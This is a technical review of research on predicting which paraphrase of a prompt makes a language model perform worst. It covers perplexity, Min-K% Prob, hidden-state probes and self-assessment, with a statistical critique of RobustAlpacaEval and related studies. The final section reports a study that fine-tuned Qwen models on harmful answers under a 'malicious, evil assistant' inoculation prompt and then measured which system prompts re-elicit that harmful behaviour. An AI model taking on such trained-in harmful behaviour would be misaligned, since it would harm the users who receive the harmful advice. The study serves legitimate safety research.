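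A narrow range and near-chance accuracy would both hide a real relation, but neither explains why some significant correlations are positive and others negative. The 2023 results are therefore stronger evidence against a general rule than against a link between perplexity and accuracy on particular tasks.

### What an average over the whole prompt hides

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, including the tokens of the input. If a change of wording makes one token $c$ times less likely and doesn't change the other probabilities, the perplexity of a $t$-token text is multiplied by $c^{1/t}$. Making one token 20 times less likely therefore raises perplexity by about 10% in a 30-token text, but by only 1% in a 300-token text.

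The 2023 data fit this calculation. For LLaMA 30B, average perplexity ranges across prompt types from 13.21 to 13.68 on SST-2, where inputs are short, but only from 12.94 to 13.01 on IMDB, where reviews are long. For OPT-IML 30B on IMDB, prompts with "commentary" had an average perplexity of 7.76 and those with "review" 7.77, although their accuracy differed by more than 4 points.

One remedy might be to look at the perplexity of the important words alone. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) studied how a difference in perplexity spreads over a text, using minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The researchers put the sentences of each pair in a prompt, once in a correct arrangement and once in an incorrect one. A model passed if the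 correct version had the lower perplexity.

They then matched the tokens of the two prompts and measured the difference in perplexity at each token. They divided the difference at the deciding words by the total difference to get the share those words explain. If the deciding words contribute 6 of 15 units, their share is 0.4. A second measure subtracts a typical token's share and accounts for whether the difference favours the correct version.

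Prins and colleagues ran this test on four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. As a check, they compared nonsense strings that differed in only one position, where one string had a real word. That position accounted for most of the difference, as it should. On two grammar tasks, one of which used pairs like "herself" and "himself", the deciding words accounted for at most half of the difference. On a task about ambiguous sentences, they accounted for more, sometimes all of it. On several tasks, part of the difference came from the full stop at the end of the sentence.

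Models could also pass for reasons unrelated to the deciding words, since accuracy did not correlate with the share that those words explained. Prins and colleagues did not measure how prompt wording affects answers, so their results bear on prompt selection only indirectly. However, they show that two almost identical prompts can differ in perplexity largely because of words that both contain. Changing a word alters the probabilities of the words after it, and the average combines these effects with the probability the model assigns to the changed word itself.

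Entropy, a related measure, reflects how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which token follows. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared entropy with the share of 64 attempts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right on mathematics questions. The Spearman coefficient averaged only 0.07 over three benchmarks, but the paper compared different questions, not different wordings of the same question.

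### Rewriting prompts to lower their perplexity

If lower perplexity improved accuracy, rewriting a prompt to reduce its perplexity should help. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the method that combines a paraphrasing model with the model that will do the task. Average accuracy rose on both of their main models, but it rose on six of seven tasks with Mistral 7B and only three of seven with Starling 7B, falling on the other four. Starling's average gain came entirely from a 14.4-point rise on GLUE CoLA, and its accuracy on the other six tasks fell by about 0.2 points on average. In a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose on all four tasks, by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

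Ordinary paraphrasing, which didn't aim for low perplexity, usually raised perplexity and often reduced accuracy. This comparison favours the method, but the method's rewrites also stayed closer to the original prompts in meaning and tended to reuse their words, so some of the benefit could come from changing the prompts less.

Liu and colleagues report correlations between perplexity and accuracy as strong as −0.96, and 12 of their 14 Pearson coefficients are negative. They calculated each coefficient from five data points, which are the average results on a task for the original prompts, SPELL's choices and the output of three rewriting methods. With five points, a coefficient must reach about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 14 do.

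Another of their experiments comes closer to testing perplexity as a way of choosing among paraphrases. They generated 100 rewrites of each prompt for Mistral and picked the one with the lowest perplexity. Picking from all 100 rewrites instead of the first ten raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.6% on GLUE CoLA, from 86.1% to 89.8% on Newspop and from 69.3% to 72.3% on AG News. These gains support a link between perplexity and accuracy within a pool of rewrites. However, they are about as large as the spread in results between the five original prompts, and they are again gains in an instruction's average accuracy over many inputs.

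Low-perplexity rewriting helped most with damaged instructions. When Liu and colleagues gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, instructions with typing errors, it averaged 51.0% on four language tasks. Ordinary paraphrasing raised this to 53.6% and low-perplexity rewriting to 65.8%, almost the same as the 65.9% it achieved from clean instructions. Typing errors are improbable and harmful, so lowering perplexity tends to remove them, whereas fluent paraphrases contain no such obvious errors to remove.

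Rewriting a prompt also risks changing its meaning. Lu and colleagues discarded 44% of their 1,319 arithmetic problems because the annotators were not all sure that the common and rare versions kept the original meaning. A system that rewrites prompts automatically would need a similar check.

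## Four predictors tried on worst-case paraphrases: RobustAlpacaEval (2024)

Gonen and colleagues and Leidinger and colleagues judged an instruction by its average accuracy over hundreds of inputs. Cao and colleagues instead scored each wording of each query separately. Their 2024 benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has 100 queries with eleven wordings each. They tested whether perplexity, Min-K% Prob, hidden states or the model's own preference could identify the wordings that did badly, and none of the four worked reliably. Some of these negative results are firmer than others, and perplexity may still be related to performance, but in opposite directions for different queries.

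### How the benchmark works

The queries come from TinyAlpacaEval, a small selection from AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. They cover many kinds of request. One, for example, asks for a week's exercise routine with a rest day, in at most 160 characters per day. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, and people checked and revised every paraphrase so that it kept the meaning and read fluently.

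The paraphrases differ by much more than a swapped synonym. The researchers compared each pair by counting the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, then dividing by the average length of the two prompts. The result averaged 0.72, or about 14 changes between two 20-word prompts.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and judged the tested model's answers against them. The score is the estimated probability that the tested model's answer wins, so 50% means that the two answers are equally good. In the documentation for Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*, the developers caution that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. A predictor tested on this benchmark therefore has to predict GPT-4 Turbo's judgement, which may differ from whether the answer is correct.

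The table gives the results in percent. For each query, the researchers calculated the lowest, average and highest scores and the standard deviation over the eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over all queries.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
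| Mistral 7B | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

Llama 2 70B did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording of each query but scored only 9.38% with the worst. This gap grows with the number of wordings compared. Llama's scores on two randomly chosen wordings of a query differed by 16.3 points on average, and its scores on the best and worst of five differed by 33.6. Going from ten wordings to eleven added only 1.3 points, which supports the researchers' decision to stop at ten paraphrases.

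Whether larger models are more robust to wording depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues conclude that they are not, because the standard deviation does not fall with size. But the scores of a model that nearly always loses cannot vary much. If we divide each Llama model's standard deviation by its average score, the ratio falls from 0.68 for the 7B and 13B models to 0.53 for the 70B model.

One query asks whether an email is spam, given its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" With the original wording, Llama 2 7B answered that it probably was, and scored 0.9922 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a paraphrase that asked it to examine "the email topic", it answered that the email did not appear to be spam, partly because the grammar and spelling were good, and scored 0.0005. The paraphrase is fluent, but a topic is not quite the same as a subject line, so even a checked paraphrase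 can change the meaning a little.

Cao and colleagues do not state how many answers a model gave to each prompt. A diagram in their slides shows one response and one score per prompt. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, also describe one response per prompt in their own experiments on the benchmark. If the models sampled their answers at random, some of the gap between the best and worst wordings is due to chance. By comparison, *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, used ten responses per paraphrase to test sensitivity to wording. Cao and colleagues also reported no error bars, which they considered less relevant to their goals.

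All seven models date from 2023 or 2024. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, though these are still sensitive to wording.

### Different models, different bad wordings

If the same wordings were bad for every model, the text alone might be enough to identify them. To check this, Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven wordings of each query by each model's scores, then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.238 across all seven models, which they class as weak agreement.

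The true agreement is even lower than this number suggests, because random rankings do not produce a W of 0. With $m$ models they produce $1/m$ on average, or 0.143 for seven. W converts into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models:

$$\bar{\rho}=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

The average correlation across all seven models is 0.11. For the three Llama models, W is 0.443 and the correlation is 0.16. The two Gemma models have the highest W, 0.548, which is strong agreement on the paper's scale, but their correlation is only 0.10. Their W is high mainly because only two models are being compared.

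The models also rarely shared the same worst wording. The two Gemma models did so for 13% of queries, compared with 9% if each model's worst wording were random. All three Llama models did so for 2%, compared with 0.8% at random. The queries on which wording mattered most also varied between models.

Cao and colleagues concluded from these results that features of the text alone were unlikely to identify the worst prompts, so they did not test sentence length, syntax or word choice. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a feature such as length could help one model and hurt another, and so predict well for each model separately even though the rankings disagree. If chance affected the single answers, it would also have made the models appear to agree less than they do. Still, a correlation of 0.11 makes a rule that works for every model unlikely, and the researchers turned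 to signals from the model itself.

### Perplexity

Gonen and colleagues' 2022 result suggested that wordings with lower perplexity should score higher. To test this, Cao and colleagues calculated Pearson's correlation between perplexity and score across the eleven wordings of each query. All eleven wordings share the query's difficulty, so difficulty cannot affect the correlation.

For the Llama models, about 45% of the coefficients were within 0.3 of zero, which the researchers call weak or no correlation. Positive and negative coefficients were almost equally common, and the paper describes the cases as spread fairly evenly across the different strengths of correlation. Results for the Gemma and Mistral models were similar. The researchers concluded that there was no definite correlation between perplexity and performance.

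The equal numbers of positive and negative coefficients are good evidence against a general rule. If the true correlation were −0.3 for every query, about 81% of the coefficients would be negative, even with only eleven wordings per query. Always picking the lowest-perplexity wording would have helped on some queries and hurt on about as many others.

The spread of the coefficients is harder to explain if there is no relation. With eleven points and no true correlation, about 63% of coefficients would fall within 0.3 of zero, 32% would be between 0.3 and 0.6 in absolute value, and 5% would be above 0.6. With 100 queries, the standard error on that 63% is about 5 points, so the reported 45% within 0.3 of zero is well below what chance would normally give. If the other 55% were split evenly between moderate and strong correlations, about 27% of the coefficients would be strong, more than five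 times the share expected by chance.

Perplexity may therefore correlate with performance on many queries, but positively for some and negatively for others. If the true correlations were scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about a third, measuring each of them on eleven wordings would give about 45% weak coefficients and 18% strong ones. These correlations would be real, but using them to choose a prompt would require knowing the direction for that query.

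Other explanations are possible. The chance figures assume that, within a query, either the perplexities or the scores follow a bell curve. The scores often don't, as the spam example shows. If one wording scores near 1 and the other ten near 0, the coefficient depends almost entirely on the perplexity of that one wording. If one of the eleven also has an unusually high perplexity, it will sometimes be the same wording by chance, which produces a coefficient near 1.

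Outliers can explain only so much, however. When scores are matched to perplexities at random, the squared coefficient averages $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ wordings, whatever the two distributions look like. For eleven wordings that is 0.1. An even split of the remaining 55% would require an average of at least

$$0.275\times0.3^2+0.275\times0.6^2\approx0.124$$

So outliers alone could not explain the number of strong correlations in an even split. Outliers could account for the results only if fewer than about 19% of the coefficients were strong, and the paper's text does not give the exact share.

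Similar wordings could also have produced the pattern. Two nearly identical paraphrases will tend to have similar perplexities and lead to similar answers, so together they count for less than two independent points. If the eleven wordings carried only as much information as six independent ones, chance would make 44% of correlations weak and 21% strong, close to what the paper describes. The large average distance between paraphrases makes such heavy clustering less likely but doesn't rule out a few tight groups.

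Length is another candidate. Longer wordings often have lower average perplexity, and they may help on queries that need detail but hurt on queries that need a short answer. Cao and colleagues left length out of their analysis, so a correlation with perplexity could be due to length.

### Min-K% Prob

One odd word in a prompt can worsen a model's response but barely change the prompt's perplexity. Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens, so it should be better at detecting such a word.

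Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) as a way to detect training data. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. They tested the measure on 394 Wikipedia articles about recent events, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older articles, which the models had probably seen. With k set to 20, its AUROC averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

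If familiar wording helps a model, wordings with a higher Min-K% Prob should score higher. Cao and colleagues repeated their perplexity analysis with this measure and found weak positive correlations, as this hypothesis predicts, but they were not statistically significant.

How much this null result rules out depends on whether the paper tested the correlation for each query or the average across queries. With eleven wordings, the correlation for a single query must exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so testing queries individually would miss most modest effects. An average over 100 queries would be far more sensitive. Its standard error would be about 0.03 if there were no relation, so an average correlation of 0.07 would be significant. The paper reports no such average, so a small but consistent effect remains possible. But even a consistent correlation of 0.1 would explain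 only 1% of the variance in scores between wordings.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest why the measure might do better at detecting training data than at ranking paraphrases. When they had ChatGPT paraphrase their Wikipedia texts before measuring them, the average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the original texts, so Min-K% Prob still separated familiar subject matter from unfamiliar after the wording had changed. All the paraphrases of a query share the same subject matter, which leaves fewer differences for the measure to detect. Prompts are also often short, and Shi and colleagues found that detection was harder for shorter texts. With k set to 20, the measure would use only six tokens of a 30-token prompt.

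### Hidden states

A model's hidden states could contain information about a prompt that no average of token probabilities shows. Cao and colleagues first looked for it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the prompts along the top two directions and shaded each point by how its wording ranked among the eleven for its query. Good and bad wordings were not clearly separated in the plots for any of the six open-weight models.

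The plots are weak evidence because two directions capture only part of the variation in a hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers. If each plot combined prompts from all the queries, as the captions suggest, the main directions probably reflected subject matter. A request for an exercise plan and a question about spam differ far more than two wordings of either one, so any difference in wording quality would probably lie in other directions.

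The second test was a probe. The researchers trained a network with three layers to give each prompt a score $r_\theta(p)$ based on its hidden state. They trained it on pairs of wordings of the same query, where $p_g$ is the wording that led to the better answer and $p_b$ the other one, using a loss function that is standard for learning from human preferences:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(p_g)-r_\theta(p_b)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

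The loss is small when the network gives the better wording a clearly higher score. It is 0.13 if the better wording scores 2 units higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the better wording scores 2 units lower. Only the difference between the two scores matters, and both wordings belong to the same query, so recognizing hard queries doesn't reduce the loss. The probe therefore directly tests discrimination between wordings of the same query.

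Cao and colleagues split the data in two ways, each time training the network on three quarters and testing it on the rest. The first split divided the wordings of each query, so the test contained new wordings of queries the network had trained on. The second divided the queries, so the test contained only queries that were new to the network. With both splits, the network gave the higher score to the better wording of a pair about 50% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

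The training set was small. When the researchers split the data by query, the network trained on about 75 queries. These yield more than 4,000 pairs, but the pairs reuse the same 825 or so prompts. A three-layer network with thousands of inputs can memorize that many examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. With a simpler probe or more training data, the researchers might have found a signal that this network missed.

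The test sets were also small. The split by query left about 25 queries for testing. The accuracy of a scorer that ranks wordings at random has a standard error of about 2.3 points on 25 queries, so a probe with a true accuracy of 54% could easily appear to be guessing. The split by wording left only about three test prompts per query, and the standard error is about 3.2 points. The experiment can rule out a strong signal that this kind of network could learn from this much data, but not a weak one.

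The researchers also trained the probe on only one model, Llama 2 7B, and did not report which layer or token position the hidden states came from. A different choice could change the result, since Fu and Barez later found a modest relation between poor performance and distances in the hidden states of Llama 2 13B on the same queries.

### The model's own preference

For the self-assessment test, Cao and colleagues asked each model which of two wordings it would answer better. They tested every pair of wordings, then only the pair made up of each query's best and worst wordings. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the wording that had led to its better answer.

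| Model | All pairs | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.05 | 49.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.84 | 50.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.02 | 58.92 |
| ChatGPT | 50.16 | 51.00 |

Only Llama 2 70B did noticeably better than guessing, scoring 58.92% on about 100 pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, which gives about 200 choices, but the two choices about a pair are not independent. The standard error is therefore between 3.5 and 5 points, which puts the result 1.8 to 2.5 standard errors above 50%. It is also the highest of four results, which makes a lucky value more likely.

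The same model's 53.02% on all pairs is closer to 50% but is stronger evidence of a real effect, because there are 55 pairs per query, or about 5,500 in total. The standard error is about 1.2 points even allowing for the overlap between pairs, so the result is about 2.6 standard errors above chance. Llama 2 70B was probably slightly better than chance at identifying its better prompts.

That ability would have had little practical value. Two random wordings of a query differed by 16.3 points on average for this model. If the model picks the better wording 53% of the time instead of 50%, the average score rises by about half a point, or a little more if it does better on pairs with larger differences.

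The other three models' results are suspiciously close to 50%, and on all pairs they are within 0.2 points of it. A model whose preferences had nothing to do with prompt quality would usually land further from 50% by chance. But a model that always chose the first prompt would score exactly 50%, because it would be right in one order and wrong in the other. These models may therefore have chosen mostly by position. Testing both orders keeps position from inflating the score, but it doesn't show what a model would prefer if position had no influence. For example, if Llama 2 70B chose by position on half of the best-against-worst pairs, it would have had to be right on about 68% of the rest to score 58.92%.

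Knowing how often each model changed its answer when the order of the prompts changed would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it. The researchers also asked the models to choose between two prompts. Having them rate each prompt separately would have avoided the problem of position.

Self-assessment may improve with size, since Llama 2 70B was the largest Llama model in the test, but one model is too little evidence for a trend, and ChatGPT did no better than chance. Training the probe on Llama 2 70B as well would have been useful, because it was the only model that showed any sign of recognizing good prompts.

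### Rewriting, voting and further training

Cao and colleagues also tried to improve the worst results without first identifying the worst prompt. They first had each Llama model rewrite the prompts according to its own preferences. If a model could identify the wordings it performs better on, rewriting should have raised its scores. The table shows average scores for this method and two others.

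| Model | Prompts unchanged | Model rewrites prompts | Voting | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.52 | 9.48 | 22.35 | 19.31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.97 | 10.82 | 17.26 | 22.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.18 | 15.65 | 31.36 | 26.44 |

Rewriting cut the average score by about half for every model. It also lowered the scores for the worst wordings, from 9.38% to 1.02% for Llama 2 70B. The model that did best in the preference test was therefore no better at using its preferences to improve a prompt.

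This is further evidence against relying on self-assessment, but it is less direct than the preference test. A model that rewrites a prompt has to produce a new wording as well as judge it, and it may omit a requirement or change the meaning. Its answer to the altered request would then lose to GPT-4 Turbo's answer even if the new wording suited the model perfectly. Drops this large seem more likely to come from altered requests than from a poor choice between equally faithful wordings, because even a model that always chose the worst original wording would have kept the meaning.

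Voting uses all the wordings at once. At each step of the answer, the method averages the probabilities that the model gives to the next token under each of the eleven wordings:

$$P(y_i\mid X,y_{<i})=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,P(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $X$ is the set of wordings and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. Voting produces one answer per query, whichever wording the user typed. With Llama 2 70B, it scored 31.36%, slightly above the average for single wordings and 22 points above the worst. With Llama 2 13B, it scored 12.4 points above the worst wording but 6.7 points below the average.

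The researchers paraphrased 10,000 prompts and further trained each model to respond to one wording as it had responded to another. The models became slightly more consistent, but their average scores fell. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to their own answers, which can contain errors.

Voting protects against a bad wording without predicting which one it is, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer because the model has to process all the wordings. Choosing a single good paraphrase in advance would take less computation, but *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) still describes a robust method for doing so as difficult to devise.

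## Distances and directions in activation space that track wording

Cao and colleagues' pairwise probe failed to separate good wordings from bad ones, but it used the hidden state of one wording at a time. Other researchers have compared hidden states with a reference, such as the user's original wording or an instruction from the model's training, or have looked for a direction that separates successes from failures. They found that these signals are related to the model's behaviour, some of them strongly, but there is much weaker evidence that any of them can find the worst wording of a single query.

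### Distance from the original wording

Fu and Barez had Llama 2 13B answer all eleven wordings of each RobustAlpacaEval query, and ArmoRM, a model trained to grade answers, gave each response a reward that combines 19 qualities, including helpfulness and safety. For each wording, the researchers also recorded the hidden state at the last token after the 20th of the model's 40 layers. They then measured how far the worst paraphrase had moved from the original and how much reward it had lost:

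$$d_q=\lVert h(x_w)-h(x_0)\rVert_2,\qquad \Delta_q=r(x_0)-r(x_w)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original wording of query $q$, $x_w$ is its worst paraphrase, $h$ is the hidden state and $r$ is the reward. The double bars denote Euclidean distance. Each query gives one distance and one drop in reward, and the Spearman correlation between the two across queries was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.52.

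Fu and Barez conclude that distance from the original can indicate the worst prompt. However, the correlation is across queries, so it only shows which queries have larger drops in reward. Suppose one query's ten paraphrases lie 5 to 10 units from the original and the worst one loses little reward, while another query's ten lie 20 to 30 units away and the worst one loses a lot. Distance and loss would rise together across the two queries even if each query's worst paraphrase were the one nearest the original.

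A correlation of this kind could arise because some queries have more varied paraphrases. If a model processes the wordings of a query very differently, its answers will probably vary more, so the worst will be worse and the best should be better. Distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a paraphrase moved towards a better or a worse answer. Comparing the distances of the best and worst paraphrases would have helped, but the paper gives only those of the worst.

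The other piece of evidence is that the worst paraphrase was further from the original, on average, than two paraphrases of the same query were from each other. This comparison has a problem too. GPT-4 was instructed to alter the structure of the original significantly, so the paraphrases may resemble one another more than they resemble the original.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the paraphrases scatter independently around a central point at a typical distance $s$, and the original lies at a distance $D$ from that point. The average squared distance is $2s^2$ between two paraphrases and $s^2+D^2$ between the original and a paraphrase. If $D$ is 1.5 times $s$, the typical distances are $1.41s$ and $1.80s$, so an average paraphrase would be 27% further from the original than from another paraphrase, whatever the quality of the answers. The worst paraphrase should therefore be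 compared with the other nine by their distances from the original.

Even a correlation of 0.36 within each query would have limited use. If distance and loss followed bell curves, the most distant of ten paraphrases would have the highest loss in about 23% of queries, compared with 10% by chance.

Random variation could also have hidden a stronger relation. Answers are sampled at random under the paper's stated setting, and the lowest of ten equally good draws falls about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean.

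Fu and Barez built a training method on their observation. It searches for a large shift in the hidden states that barely changes how well the model predicts the desired answer, then trains the model to produce that answer despite the shift. They report that the method raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The method never has to identify a worst prompt, so these gains don't show that distance predicts which prompt is worst.

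### Distance from instructions used in training

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, linked distances between hidden states to lost accuracy. They asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for standard test tasks and compared these with instructions the models had seen in training. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions, depending on the model.

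To explain why performance dropped more on some tasks than others, the researchers recorded the hidden state in the second-to-last layer at the first output token. They then used these states to measure the distance from each new instruction to the nearest training instruction. The table gives results for Flan-T5 11B, a model trained on a large collection of instructions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other groups come from BIG-bench, a varied benchmark.

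| Tasks | Average distance to nearest training instruction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| BIG-bench, two options | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| BIG-bench, several categories | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

The four groups rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. When the researchers plotted accuracy loss against distance in more detail, they found a weak relation in the expected direction (p = 0.08).

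Sun and colleagues then trained a small add-on for the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 so that it would respond similarly to equivalent instructions. Accuracy rose most on the two-option tasks, by 4.2%, and the distance to the training instructions also shrank most there, from 30.1 to 27.9. But accuracy also rose by 0.4% on the BIG-bench question-answering tasks, where the distance grew slightly, from 22.4 to 23.0, so getting closer to the training instructions was not necessary for an improvement.

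Another of their experiments suggests why familiar instructions might help. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better on average with an instruction from training that described the wrong task than with a correct instruction it had not seen. The wrong instruction asked for the same answer format, which may explain part of its advantage. The result fits Gonen and colleagues' idea that familiar prompts work better, although familiarity here is measured by comparison with known training instructions instead of by perplexity. As with Gonen and colleagues' results, the distances and accuracies are averages over many inputs, so they do not rank the wordings of one query.

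### A direction for following instructions

The weights of a linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, define a direction in the space of hidden states. The weighted sum of a hidden state's values measures how far the state lies along that direction. Once researchers have found the weights, they can score any single prompt without the reference point that a distance requires.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a response will obey an explicit instruction. They built on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including certain keywords. Each of their prompts combined one such instruction with a task, such as writing a CV. They labelled each prompt by whether the model's response obeyed the instruction and trained a linear probe on the hidden states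 from before the response. The probe's weights define what they call the instruction-following dimension. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the same general technique to predict whether an answer will be correct.

The probe worked on tasks it had not seen, with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the model. On types of instruction it had not seen, it did little better than guessing. Heo and colleagues also moved the hidden states along the direction while the model was answering:

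$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

Here $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Shifting along $w$ made the models obey more often than random shifts did, without making the responses worse in other ways. The direction therefore affects behaviour, at least to some extent.

The direction reportedly has more to do with how a prompt is phrased than with how hard the task or instruction is. If so, it would be the kind of signal that perplexity did not provide. But the test used only 20 prompts and one type of instruction. Even a direction that responds strongly to phrasing might not rank the better of two wordings higher.

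The main AUROC can't settle the question, because much of it could come from recognizing the type of instruction. Suppose a model follows one type of instruction 90% of the time and another, equally common type 10% of the time. A predictor that uses only the type will rank a random success above a random failure in 81% of pairs and tie in another 18%. Counting ties as half, it reaches an AUROC of 0.90 without using the wording.

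Success rates in Heo and colleagues' data also differed widely between types. If they pooled the types when calculating AUROC, as their description of the split suggests, knowing the type alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.91, higher than the probe's. A probe that had mostly learned to recognize types would generalize to new tasks and fail on new types, as theirs did. The effect of moving the hidden states suggests that the direction contains information besides type, but does not show how much that information contributes to the AUROC.

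In a companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), Heo and colleagues report that internal states were somewhat better than existing methods at estimating whether a model had followed an instruction, but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a more general signal. They trained probes on nine tasks, from writing a sentence of a given length to avoiding toxic language, using three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A single probe trained on all nine tasks never matched the peak accuracy of the single-task probes, and most probes transferred poorly to other tasks. Heo and colleagues' signal also failed on new types of instruction, so a probe for one kind of request may be useless for another.

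Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that the probes' accuracy stayed near 50% until the response began, then rose sharply. They conclude that models check instructions while writing and do little planning beforehand. Their design can't show whether a model's hidden states predict its own success, so it doesn't settle the apparent conflict with Heo and colleagues. The responses came from a fixed collection, written by four models or taken from existing texts, and half were wrong. The researchers gave these responses to each tested model and labelled its hidden states by whether the supplied response was right. Because a language model processes text from left to right, its hidden states before the response are the same whichever response follows. Those earlier states couldn't reveal whether the response was right, except through differences in how often each prompt came with a right response.

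*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) suggests why internal signals might track wording. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token position to another. The researchers found heads whose output, when translated into the model's vocabulary, gives words that describe the task. Across 17 tasks, these heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

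The same heads were active whether the prompt stated the task or demonstrated it with examples, but prompts with the same meaning activated them to different degrees. Weaker activation made it harder for other heads to retrieve the right answer. Some failures occurred because the model also represented a competing task, which diluted the signal for the intended one. Familiarity doesn't rule out this kind of failure, since a fluent and predictable prompt could still activate the wrong task. A predictor could measure how strongly a prompt activates these heads before the model answers, but only after someone has identified the heads and decided which task the prompt should activate.

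### Similarity to a prompt used in training

The strongest correlations come from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's question, bring back a behaviour that a model learned in training. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions too.

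Each training example began with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Earlier research had found that such a prompt, known as an inoculation prompt, ties the bad behaviour to the prompt and reduces it when the prompt is absent. The 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. Other prompts produced rates in between, and the researchers wanted to predict which ones would raise the rate most.

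They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the full prompt, before the model had written anything. As a reference, they averaged the hidden states of all the training examples. They then scored each system prompt $t$ by its cosine similarity to that average, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular:

$$a_t=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\mu\big)$$

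Here $Q$ is a set of questions, $h(q,t)$ is the hidden state for question $q$ under system prompt $t$, and $\mu$ is the average over the training examples.

In a second experiment, they trained models to answer in a foreign language and in capital letters, with an inoculation prompt about capitals. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between each similarity measure and how often the behaviour returned. The text measure uses a separate embedding model to compare the system prompt with the inoculation prompt.

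| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative coefficients for text are plausible given the wording of the prompts. Those such as "Do not write in uppercase" share their subject with the inoculation prompt but give the opposite instruction. A request to write like a royal herald may well suggest capitals without mentioning them.

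One reason the hidden-state correlations are so high is that Kwon and colleagues averaged over many questions. The hidden state at the last token reflects the question as well as the system prompt, and the two can interact. We can write the similarity for one prompt and one question as

$$a_{t,q}=m+\alpha_t+\beta_q+\varepsilon_{t,q}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $\alpha_t$ is the general effect of the prompt, $\beta_q$ is the effect of the question and $\varepsilon_{t,q}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. Because every prompt appears with the same questions, $\beta_q$ cancels out when we compare two prompts. The last term does not cancel, but averaging over $n$ questions divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ if the combinations vary independently.

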